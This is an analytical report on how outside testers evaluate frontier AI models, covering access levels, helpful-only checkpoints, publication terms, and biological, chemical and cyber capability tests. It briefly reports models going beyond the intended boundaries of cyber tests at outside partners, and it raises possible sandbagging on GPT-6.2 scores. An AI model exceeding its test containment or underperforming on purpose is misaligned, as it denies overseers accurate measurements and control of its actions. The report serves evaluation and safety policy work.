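The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Testers have often had far less. Charnock and colleagues report that those who examined Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that in three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses with tools they already have. There is rarely time to design a new test, build a harness for it or repeat failed runs. A short test can therefore miss a model's ability, or exaggerate it if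 nobody has time to notice a flawed question or an unusually lucky run.

Developers object that a long testing window may delay the release, and that the model may change so much in 20 days that the tester ends up describing a version the public never gets. Developers can partly address the second problem by giving the tester each new checkpoint and keeping the old ones available for comparison. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the group had access to several checkpoints throughout its assessment.

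Extra access, time or information does not make up for a lack of the others. A tester with five days will not get through a thousand pages of internal reports. A complete description of the training data would not help a tester much in finding a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) if they could only send the model requests and read its replies.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

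| | Access to the model | Information | Time | Mistakes it helps to remove | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and control of the classifiers | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Taking a refusal for inability | Minor updates and low-risk models |
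| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds tool configurations, run settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Missing rare answers, eliciting too little, misreading the developer's scores | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and the classifiers themselves | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Missing hidden abilities or sandbagging, accepting flawed internal results | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test |

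The researchers matched the levels to three phrases in the EU code, which defines "appropriate" access as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The code is ambiguous, so the matching is their own interpretation, and they relied on public accounts of what testers had received. AL1 is the lowest level, but a one-week test falls short of it however good the access. The researchers think developers could offer AL2 now. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given parts of it to the British and American government institutes, including classifier scores and details of how their safeguards work.

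A developer may, for example, give testers deep access to a model but only a few days to test it, so a single label for the arrangement can mislead. A report should separately state the depth of access, the information provided and the number of days allowed for testing.

### What a helpful-only version revealed

SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI models show the difference one extra form of access can make. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. OpenAI switched off the content filters but left the model's own refusals in place.

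Refusals hardly affected the question sets. The model refused nothing on two of the four sets and less than 5% on each of the others. Refusals were a bigger problem in the agent tests, in which a model works through a task with software tools. The model partly or completely refused in 23% of attempts to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening of commercial orders. On a second agent test, a protein-design workflow with possible harmful uses, it refused so often on most of the tasks that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the remaining attempts.

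For example, suppose a tester gives a model a task 20 times, and the model refuses 16 times and succeeds in three of the other four runs. It scores 15% if the tester counts refusals as failures and 75% if the tester excludes them. The 75% is based on only four runs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Those four runs may also be unrepresentative, because the model might help only when it interprets the task as harmless.

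GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run of the planning task, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. These answers made scoring even harder, because neither way of counting refusals handles them well.

The refusals also hindered SecureBio's own scientists. Three of them spent about 22 hours talking to the checkpoints, and two could not assess the model's knowledge of their virology specialties because it kept refusing to discuss them.

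SecureBio had access to two versions of the same GPT-5.6 Sol checkpoint, one that OpenAI described as representative of the launch model and one that was helpful-only. The representative version refused the screening task outright. SecureBio found that the helpful-only version did better on the task than any model the group had tested before. On most attempts, it found a known method of evading one commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

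If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it would have seen only refusals and couldn't have told whether the model was able to do what it refused to do. Tests of the second version showed that the model was able to, and that the refusals were preventing it. A developer needs to know this before release, because refusals protect the public only until someone finds a way around them or trains them out of a stolen copy. Testing the launch candidate was still useful because it showed how the intended product would respond.

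The cleanest comparison is between the ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which share a checkpoint. GPT-5.5 was a different model, so its results could differ because of ability as well as access. Training away the refusals may still change ability slightly, so a tester should ask how the developer made the helpful-only version and whether it does as well as the ordinary one on harmless tasks.

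### When to review an experiment instead of repeating it

The most important test is sometimes too expensive for any outsider to run, as it was with gpt-oss. Refusals offer little protection in a downloadable model because users can train them away, so OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning could raise the model to the High level in biology or cyber.

OpenAI gave the outside reviewers records of the model's test runs and details of its fine-tuning. The reviewers sent back structured recommendations. OpenAI recorded in its research paper and the system card which of these it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own summary in October 2025 (METR, 2025).

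A review of this kind can catch a weak training method, an unfair comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. When an experiment is meant to find the worst case, it is most useful for the reviewer to ask whether the company tried hard enough. If a developer trains a model badly, the model will stay harmless, and no one could tell from the score alone that the training was poor. An experienced reviewer may notice that the data were too narrow or that the training stopped too early.

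OpenAI argued that outsiders without its infrastructure would probably not have learned much about the worst case by running their own tests. That is plausible, but the company also had an interest in keeping control of the experiment. Reviewing a developer's experiment makes most sense when it costs far more than a tester can spend, the developer will share the raw records as well as the conclusions, and there is still time to change the method. Testers should run cheap experiments themselves.

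As a middle course, the developer can do the expensive training and then let outsiders test the resulting model with their own private questions. The outsiders would still depend on the developer's training, but they would no longer have to trust its choice of questions or its grading. If the model is downloadable, researchers can also fine-tune it themselves after release, but by then the developer cannot recall the copies.

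### Who controls what a tester publishes

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with outside testers. The agreements allow testers to use their work for non-commercial research and publication on two main conditions. Testers must not disclose confidential information without permission, and they must first submit the work to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information includes unreleased models, everything those models produce, and whatever testers create with them.

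The definition of an unreleased model covers any version that the public still does not have on the day the tester wants to publish. The main model usually stops being confidential at launch, but early checkpoints and helpful-only versions may never be released. These versions reveal the most about dangerous abilities, and testers can need OpenAI's approval to publish results from them long after the product is on sale. In one extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

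The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, wrote AEF-1 as a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, with contributions from SecureBio and METR. One condition is that testers get enough technical access to assess whatever the test is about. SecureBio has published its own rules under the standard's headings, with some additions. Under these rules, SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports. Developers see a report in advance and may point out confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

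| Question | Extracts and principles that OpenAI published | SecureBio's rules under AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves publication? | OpenAI, in writing | SecureBio, after the developer has seen the report |
| What may the developer check? | Confidentiality and factual accuracy | Confidential business information |
| May the developer remove a bad result? | The extracts do not rule it out if the result comes from an unreleased model | No |
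| Can payment depend on the result? | No | No |
| Must the report disclose funding? | Not covered in the extracts | Yes |

The two sets of terms are consistent on payment but conflict on approval. A developer that has to approve a report in writing can refuse, while SecureBio does not allow developers to suppress a finding because it is unfavourable. When developers check a report for factual accuracy, they do catch real errors, such as a wrong version number. But a company could also describe a disputed interpretation as an inaccuracy, and the published extracts do not name anyone to settle the disagreement.

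Testers have dealt with developers' review of their reports partly through informal understandings and partly through disclosure. METR says at the start of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about safety, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It thinks it is reasonable for a developer to check that a report does not accidentally reveal secrets.

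METR nevertheless told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and so advised against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR published this candid warning under OpenAI's own review, which suggests that OpenAI was not using its power heavily. Still, readers cannot learn much from published reports about any that were not published. If a developer blocked a finding, the confidentiality terms might also prevent the tester from saying so, because the extracts make the terms of the agreement confidential too.

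SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where public disclosure is appropriate, so that readers don't have to rely on a sentence quoted in a system card. If it leaves something out, it indicates whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. An omission in a biology report may have nothing to do with the developer, because SecureBio also withholds some details on its own initiative. A full account of how a model evaded DNA screening, for example, could help someone cause harm.

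A better contract would list the only grounds on which a developer can object, set a deadline for objections and allow the tester to say publicly that it has withheld a finding. Testers can also repeat their work on the released model. METR can freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depend only on information that is now public, and one of OpenAI's extracts exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version. Repeating the work on the released model would not recover findings from a helpful-only version.

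### Payment

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes nothing from others, and it discloses the arrangement in each public report. METR declines payment but accepts free use of models. Free use can be worth a lot of money in a long agent test, so funding disclosures should include it too.

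Even if a developer promises that payment will not depend on the result, it can still hire a friendlier tester next time. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the founding members and the initial money. This would weaken the link between a company's fee and a tester's report. But the forum's members are developers, so someone else would need to choose the testers. Otherwise, the companies would collectively keep the influence that each had given up.

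### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Charnock and colleagues describe how someone could use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. With white-box access, a determined attacker might recover some of its parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. A list of successful attacks on the safeguards would help criminals, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even honest testers who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

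Giving testers access also takes staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, explain the tools, answer questions and fix things that break, usually in the weeks when they are also preparing a launch. A company that gives five groups deep access has to do much of this five times.

The most detailed attempt to classify the security risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It drew on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project. The framework has seven categories of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. A matrix rates the severity of each category for six types of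 access, so that a developer can match its precautions to the access a tester will have.

The remedies are mostly familiar from other security work. Testers get only the access their task requires, and it expires on a fixed date. Hurel and colleagues assign each precaution to the developer, the tester or both, which matters because secrets can leak from a tester's laptop as easily as from a company's server. Charnock and colleagues add logs of who opened which files, secure rooms for the most sensitive documents and one staff member to handle the tester's requests. They also suggest letting testers use some grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled connection, so that the model stays on the developer's computers. Standard terms would shorten negotiations for both sides.

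These measures address most of the objections to AL2, since a tester can fine-tune a model or read log-probabilities through a controlled connection. They are less convincing for AL3. More advanced methods, which would let outsiders compute on a model without seeing its secrets, are still slow for large models and awkward to run. Until someone tries white-box testing on a closed model, developers can fairly say nobody knows how well the precautions would work. An on-site trial with one trusted tester would be a sensible way to find out.

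The agreement needs to cover what the model might do during testing, as well as what the tester might reveal. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two outside partners, in set-ups whose controls had not kept up with the models' abilities.

### Terms to settle before testing starts

Most of these terms are much easier to agree before the first result arrives, when neither side knows whom they will favour.

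- The question the test should answer, and whether the tester will run its own experiment or review the developer's.
- The exact checkpoints, how each differs from the version planned for release, and how quickly the developer will report a change.
- Which safeguards are on. The agreement should treat the classifiers and the model's own refusals separately, and say whether the tester gets a helpful-only version.
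- The depth of access, item by item: chain of thought, log-probabilities, fine-tuning, classifier responses, internals.
- The documents the developer will supply, such as the system prompt, its own test results and known weaknesses, with a delivery date early enough for the tester to use them.
- The number of working days, counted from the first day on which access actually works, and what happens if the developer replaces the model halfway through.
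- The harness, tools, computing budget and request limits. OpenAI itself wants assessments to disclose the harness and the resources available, along with the system tested, the elicitation methods and the checks on the results.
- Protection for the tester's questions. The developer should agree not to train on them, and the tester should keep a private set that it never shares. OpenAI can arrange not to retain a tester's data where the work requires it.
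- Payment, including free use of models, with a ban on any link to the results and a commitment to disclose it.
- Publication: who approves the report, on what grounds they can object and by what date. The terms should cover results from versions that the public will never get, and let the tester say when it has left something out.
- Containment. Both sides should write down which systems the model may reach, who watches it, who can stop the test and whom to call if it gets out.
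- The end of access, including when accounts close, what the tester must delete, and whether it can return to the same checkpoint later to check a disputed result.

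## Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons

Testers have to decide what kinds of help from a model would matter. A biological attack generally requires someone to choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it, put it into a usable form and release it. An attacker who gets stuck at any of these stages fails, so a model adds most to the danger when it helps with the stage that would otherwise have stopped that person, and little when it helps with something they could have managed anyway.

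People would get stuck at different stages depending on what they already know. OpenAI thinks one of the main bottlenecks for novices is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. Experts already have those skills, and OpenAI thinks an important bottleneck for them is designing a new pathogen. It therefore tests for its High threshold with questions about laboratory problems and for its Critical threshold with design tasks.

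The value of the tests depends on these hypotheses. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) also described access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. If that barrier stops most novices from starting laboratory work, a high troubleshooting score overstates the danger from them. The same score could still indicate danger from a trained scientist who has a laboratory but lacks one particular skill.

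### Expert question sets

Question sets are the cheapest method, because testers can reuse them on every new model. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical virology, some with images, and focuses on experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio chose lab methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material.

Virologists with PhDs wrote and reviewed the questions. Each one presents a laboratory situation followed by four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, since even four statements allow 16 combinations. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

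The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54%. Both outscored every expert who had taken the test, but all-or-nothing marking exaggerates the gap. If every question had six statements and the test-taker judged each one independently, someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would score roughly 22%, and someone who judged 90% correctly would score 53%. The experts also often answered only some of the questions, so their ranking against the models is not very precise.

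SecureBio has three other question sets. The GPT-5.6 scores below are for the strongest configurations in OpenAI's system card, some of which may have used the helpful-only version.

| SecureBio question set | What it covers | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | 60.0% |
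| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens that worry experts most | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 68.3% |

World-Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions. A grader checks each answer against a list of points it must include and points it must not include. The model is unlikely to answer correctly by guessing, but a good answer that the question's author did not foresee may lose marks.

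SecureBio's two reports seem to give different scores for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio. The report on GPT-5.5 gives 53.2%. In its later report, SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's system card gives 59.7%. Neither SecureBio in its summary nor OpenAI in the card explains the difference. Most likely, the scores belong to different versions of the model. The lower score comes from a checkpoint that SecureBio tested in April, while the later comparison seems to be with the model that OpenAI released. Refusals can't explain the whole gap, because the checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions, and full marks on all of those would have raised its score only to 58.1%.

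The settings may also have differed. In October 2026 OpenAI corrected SecureBio's World-Class Bio result for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The original score was higher because Astra could search the web during the test, while the models in the comparison could not. Even the original score was well below GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Sol is an older model, which is a good reason to check the settings and refusal rates before comparing scores from different reports.

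OpenAI's four question sets for the High threshold include a version of the virology test.

| Question set | Size and format | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions, select all true statements | 31% | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions, short answers | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 questions, multiple choice | 80% | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct |
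| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions, short answers | 36.4% | 48.0% |

ProtocolQA Open-Ended is the only one of the four that every GPT-5.6 model failed. Its questions present common published laboratory procedures with serious errors added and describe the results, and the model has to say how to fix the procedures. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but scientists wrote its procedures from their own unpublished laboratory work, so a model cannot have memorised them. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two sets are only 4.5 points apart. It passed TroubleshootingBench and failed ProtocolQA mostly because the human scientists did much better on ProtocolQA. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on how well the best two or three happened to do.

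Refusals can also decide whether a model passes. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. On a set of biological risk questions that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%, Infobae reported. GPT-Rosalind-6 was still just under the 80% threshold, but its score rose to 85.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This adjustment may overstate what the model knows, since it may not have known the answers it withheld, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate than to underestimate.

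Some of these sets are becoming so easy that they barely distinguish one model from another. GPT-5.6 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on two of them, and OpenAI suggested that the tests might be saturated and the differences might be noise. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. It found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about which model is better, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. The average score can therefore stay almost the same while models improve on the questions that matter most.

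Even a hard test question makes the model's task easier, because an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and included the relevant facts. A novice whose cultured cells are dying may not know which facts are relevant.

### Agent tasks with biology software

SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three agent tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, designing fragments that get past the screening of commercial DNA orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. The model gets a command line, a programming language and specialist software. SecureBio averages the model's score over ten runs.

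GPT-5.5 matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on all three tasks and beat the median human expert, but it did not set a new high score on any of them. SecureBio's reviewers saw strong biological reasoning in the transcripts, but also simple mistakes such as badly indented code. Failing a task because of such a mistake is weak evidence of safety, since a user with some programming experience could fix it in a minute.

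SecureBio's ABLE test covers the design of a protein in nine tasks, including planning the whole project, finding the protein's structure, choosing design software, generating new versions and picking the most promising ones. SecureBio grades most of the tasks against reference answers or published findings. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results of any model on every task it attempted, but it refused the planning steps.

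ReproBAIT tests whether a model can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. This matters because developers may withhold such a tool for safety reasons but still publish the method. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, the same as GPT-5.5, and the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 85%. The newer model therefore improved much less here than on World-Class Bio.

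Agent tests are closer to real work than question sets are, but they take place entirely on a computer. When a model designs a new protein for ABLE, other software estimates whether the protein would function, and nobody makes it. Such estimates can be unreliable, as one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold shows. The model sees five proteins that structure-prediction software rated as high-quality candidates, and it has to find the only one that binds to a target, according to a private collection of laboratory results. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI set the test's threshold at 30%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach it.

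OpenAI's other two tests for Critical have a similar purpose. In one, the model receives 5,000 laboratory measurements of how well altered versions of a gene therapy virus assemble, then predicts 1,000 more. OpenAI scores the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the versions in the right order and around 0 if its order is no better than chance. A freely available protein model scores 0.288. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, almost the same as GPT-5.5 and below the threshold of 0.600. In the other test, the model designs DNA sequences and has to beat a free design program at least 90% of the time, which GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to do.

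*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some new tests added in the GPT-6.2 card. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely each of 21 experiments is to support a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied the results, which they had not yet made public. This is valuable because the model cannot have read the answers, but 21 results are too few to detect a small improvement. An outside group, Sequitur Research, used three harmless organisms as stand-ins to measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. Such a test is relevant to the engineering-cycle part of OpenAI's Critical definition.

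### Open-ended probing by specialists

Specialists who talk to a model freely can follow up on surprising answers. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints. They worked without an answer key and gave written judgements instead of a score.

They could also use material that no question set contains. In one conversation, a scientist gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched those in a follow-up study. When the scientist then showed it two figures from that study, it interpreted them correctly. The study had not yet been published, so the model could hardly have memorised either answer.

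The specialists also found mistakes that a score would not have shown. The model misread a published paper and defended its false conclusion until the scientist pointed out the error. An expert can catch a mistake like this, but a novice might spend several weeks on work that depends on it.

SecureBio's assessment reflected this difference between users. GPT-5.5 usually discussed concepts but withheld practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit its value to novices, but that it could still help experienced people see where a project was likely to get stuck or choose the right design software. SecureBio's specialists tested the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with possible harmful uses, although its poor judgement meant that a person still had to guide it. According to OpenAI's summary of the assessment, those who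 could benefit included laboratory experts with little computing experience.

Probing has no comparison group, so a specialist can say that an answer was useful, but not how much longer the same work would have taken with a search engine. The result also depends on who takes part, because three other virologists might have asked about different things.

### Trials with people

Trials comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet are cheapest to run on computer tasks. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and universities gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts with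 internet access for four of the sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the safeguards.

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and most earlier ones had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory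 board, but had no authority over the design.

Participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks simulated producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

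The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
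| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The partial results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and it grew cells successfully about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the tasks after the first into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step in 21 of the 22 cases. The difference in cell growing was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. That is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone, because regular attendees may differ between the groups.

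The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low completion rates. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that pooled the results of all five tasks and adjusted for task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, but it makes a very large effect look unlikely for people and AI models like those in the trial.

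### How high scores and a null result can both be right

The trial's organisers picked the models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. People with access to those models did no better on the main measure than those without access. These results are compatible because the benchmark tests the model's answers, while the trial tests what a beginner manages to do with them.

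Some of the models' help did not carry over to lab work. Growing cells requires clean technique and the ability to tell by looking whether the cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph would have been an obvious way to ask what had gone wrong.

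Help with a single task is also harder to detect when a trial measures whether people complete a whole chain of tasks. In the trial, people with AI were about 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells. If AI had made no difference to the other core tasks, that alone would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 8.2%. In a group of 77 people, that means about six successes instead of five, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

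The 4.16-fold effect on a computer and the rough estimate of 1.4-fold in a laboratory are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues measured the computer-based part of the work, where an AI model can supply the finished product. In the laboratory, a person still had to use the model's answer to produce cells and DNA.

It is harder to say how far the laboratory result applies to current models. When the trial began, the best models available included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Some of the participants' difficulties came from the models' errors rather than from manual work. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave them wrong sequences and wrong materials. GPT-5.5 has since beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments in ABC-Bench, so newer models probably make fewer of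 these errors. There is less reason to think that newer models have improved people's manual skills, such as pipetting.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They think benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps novices, but that their own trial may understate what more skilled users could achieve. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. It also provides no direct evidence about experts. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps them, although SecureBio's specialists thought experienced people might benefit more from the answers GPT-5.5 would give.

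OpenAI sensibly treats high scores as a reason for precaution. If a model did badly on these questions with its refusals removed and with good elicitation, it probably couldn't teach anyone virology. A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't measure how many more people would succeed with the model's help.

### Findings on the newest models

In the latest outside assessment, SecureBio found no distinct step change in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological ability. The model was still highly capable, scoring higher than earlier models on some tests and lower on others. SecureBio was more concerned about the safeguards. OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry, as it had rated GPT-5.6.

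In a review of the GPT-6.2 system card, the blogger thezvi noted that scores had fallen slightly on OpenAI's tests for High and risen slightly overall on those for Critical. He doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident, partly because of possible sandbagging. A more ordinary explanation for the lower scores is saturation, which OpenAI had already suspected in two of these test sets, but the scores alone cannot settle which explanation is right.

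### Chemical weapons

Chemistry gets much less testing of its own. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because it considers the potential harm greater, and it uses their results to rate biology and chemistry together. It makes sense to put biology first because a pathogen can multiply and spread from person to person, while the harm from most chemicals is limited by how much of them someone makes and releases. This difference comes up in the discussion of *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But it also suggests that the bottlenecks differ. Making a large enough quantity matters more for a chemical weapon, and virology questions do not test whether a model can help with that.

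Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark with CAISSI to try to fill the gap, and announced it in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover topics including molecular design, synthesis procedures and the handling of information. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhDs checked them. Scale says earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that could be asked for good or bad purposes.

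Scale ran about 30 models on DualChem. FedScoop reported that they typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly and that the best reached about 67%. The article gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say whether 67% is a student's level or a specialist's. No novices took part either, although Scale's research lead said novice uplift was one of the things the team wanted to study. DualChem measures how accurately models answer questions, and, as in biology, it is uncertain how far that accuracy translates into uplift.

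The researchers also compared the models' judgement of each question with that of experts, and the two often differed considerably on how serious the potential for harm was. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Answering an ambiguous question is not necessarily a mistake, since most people who ask how to make a compound have a legitimate reason. But the researchers had expected models to answer more often when the benefit was high and the risk low, and it is worrying that they found no such pattern.

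ChemBench, an earlier benchmark for general chemistry, has more than 2,700 questions and was used to compare 31 models with 19 human specialists. OpenAI's o1 scored twice as high as the best human, according to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*. The models were weaker on chemical safety and on questions that required reasoning about a molecule's shape, partly because they received molecules as lines of text.

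Newer models are much better at working with molecular structures. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from published drug research that require a model to reconstruct molecules from drawings and predict how they will behave. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%. MedChemBench tests useful science, and a good score does not mean that a model would help someone make a weapon. But the score rose by 25 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while the same two models' World-Class Bio scores, which may not be comparable, show no such jump. A developer that judges a model's chemistry skills by its biology results could miss an increase of that size.

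## Testing for the ability to attack computer systems

A model with a command line can attack a computer by itself, whereas a person still has to do the laboratory work in biology, however much virology the model knows. Testers can therefore give the model a practice target and see how far it gets. Most cyber tests measure what a model does alone in this way, and there is much less evidence about how much a model would help a human attacker.

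### Which parts of an attack a model could do

An attack on a company's network usually has several stages. The attacker finds a computer reachable from the internet and gets into it using a flaw in its software or a stolen password. The attacker then learns how the network is laid out, takes over more powerful accounts, and moves from machine to machine until they reach something worth stealing or breaking. Staff or security software may notice the attack at any point.

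A model can save a person time at each stage of an attack, for example by searching thousands of lines of code for a flaw. A model that could complete every stage without help would be a bigger change, because skilled attackers are scarce and can work on only a few targets at once, whereas someone with enough computing power could run a hundred copies of a model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three catastrophes that the company wants to prevent: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each one, OpenAI assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need. It also considers users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps and spread them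 over several accounts, a tactic that a test of single requests would not catch.

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. They have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and the search is much the same whether the searcher plans to report the flaw or use it. British government teams have run AI models over their departments' published code, according to the UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab*, and OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for flaws it found during testing.

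Attackers and defenders both look for flaws, but a defender can often stop after showing that a flaw exists, while an attacker also needs an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and a way to avoid detection. Scores for exploiting flaws and evading security tools are therefore better evidence about misuse than scores for finding flaws. These skills also have a legitimate use, since companies pay people to test their security by breaking into their systems.

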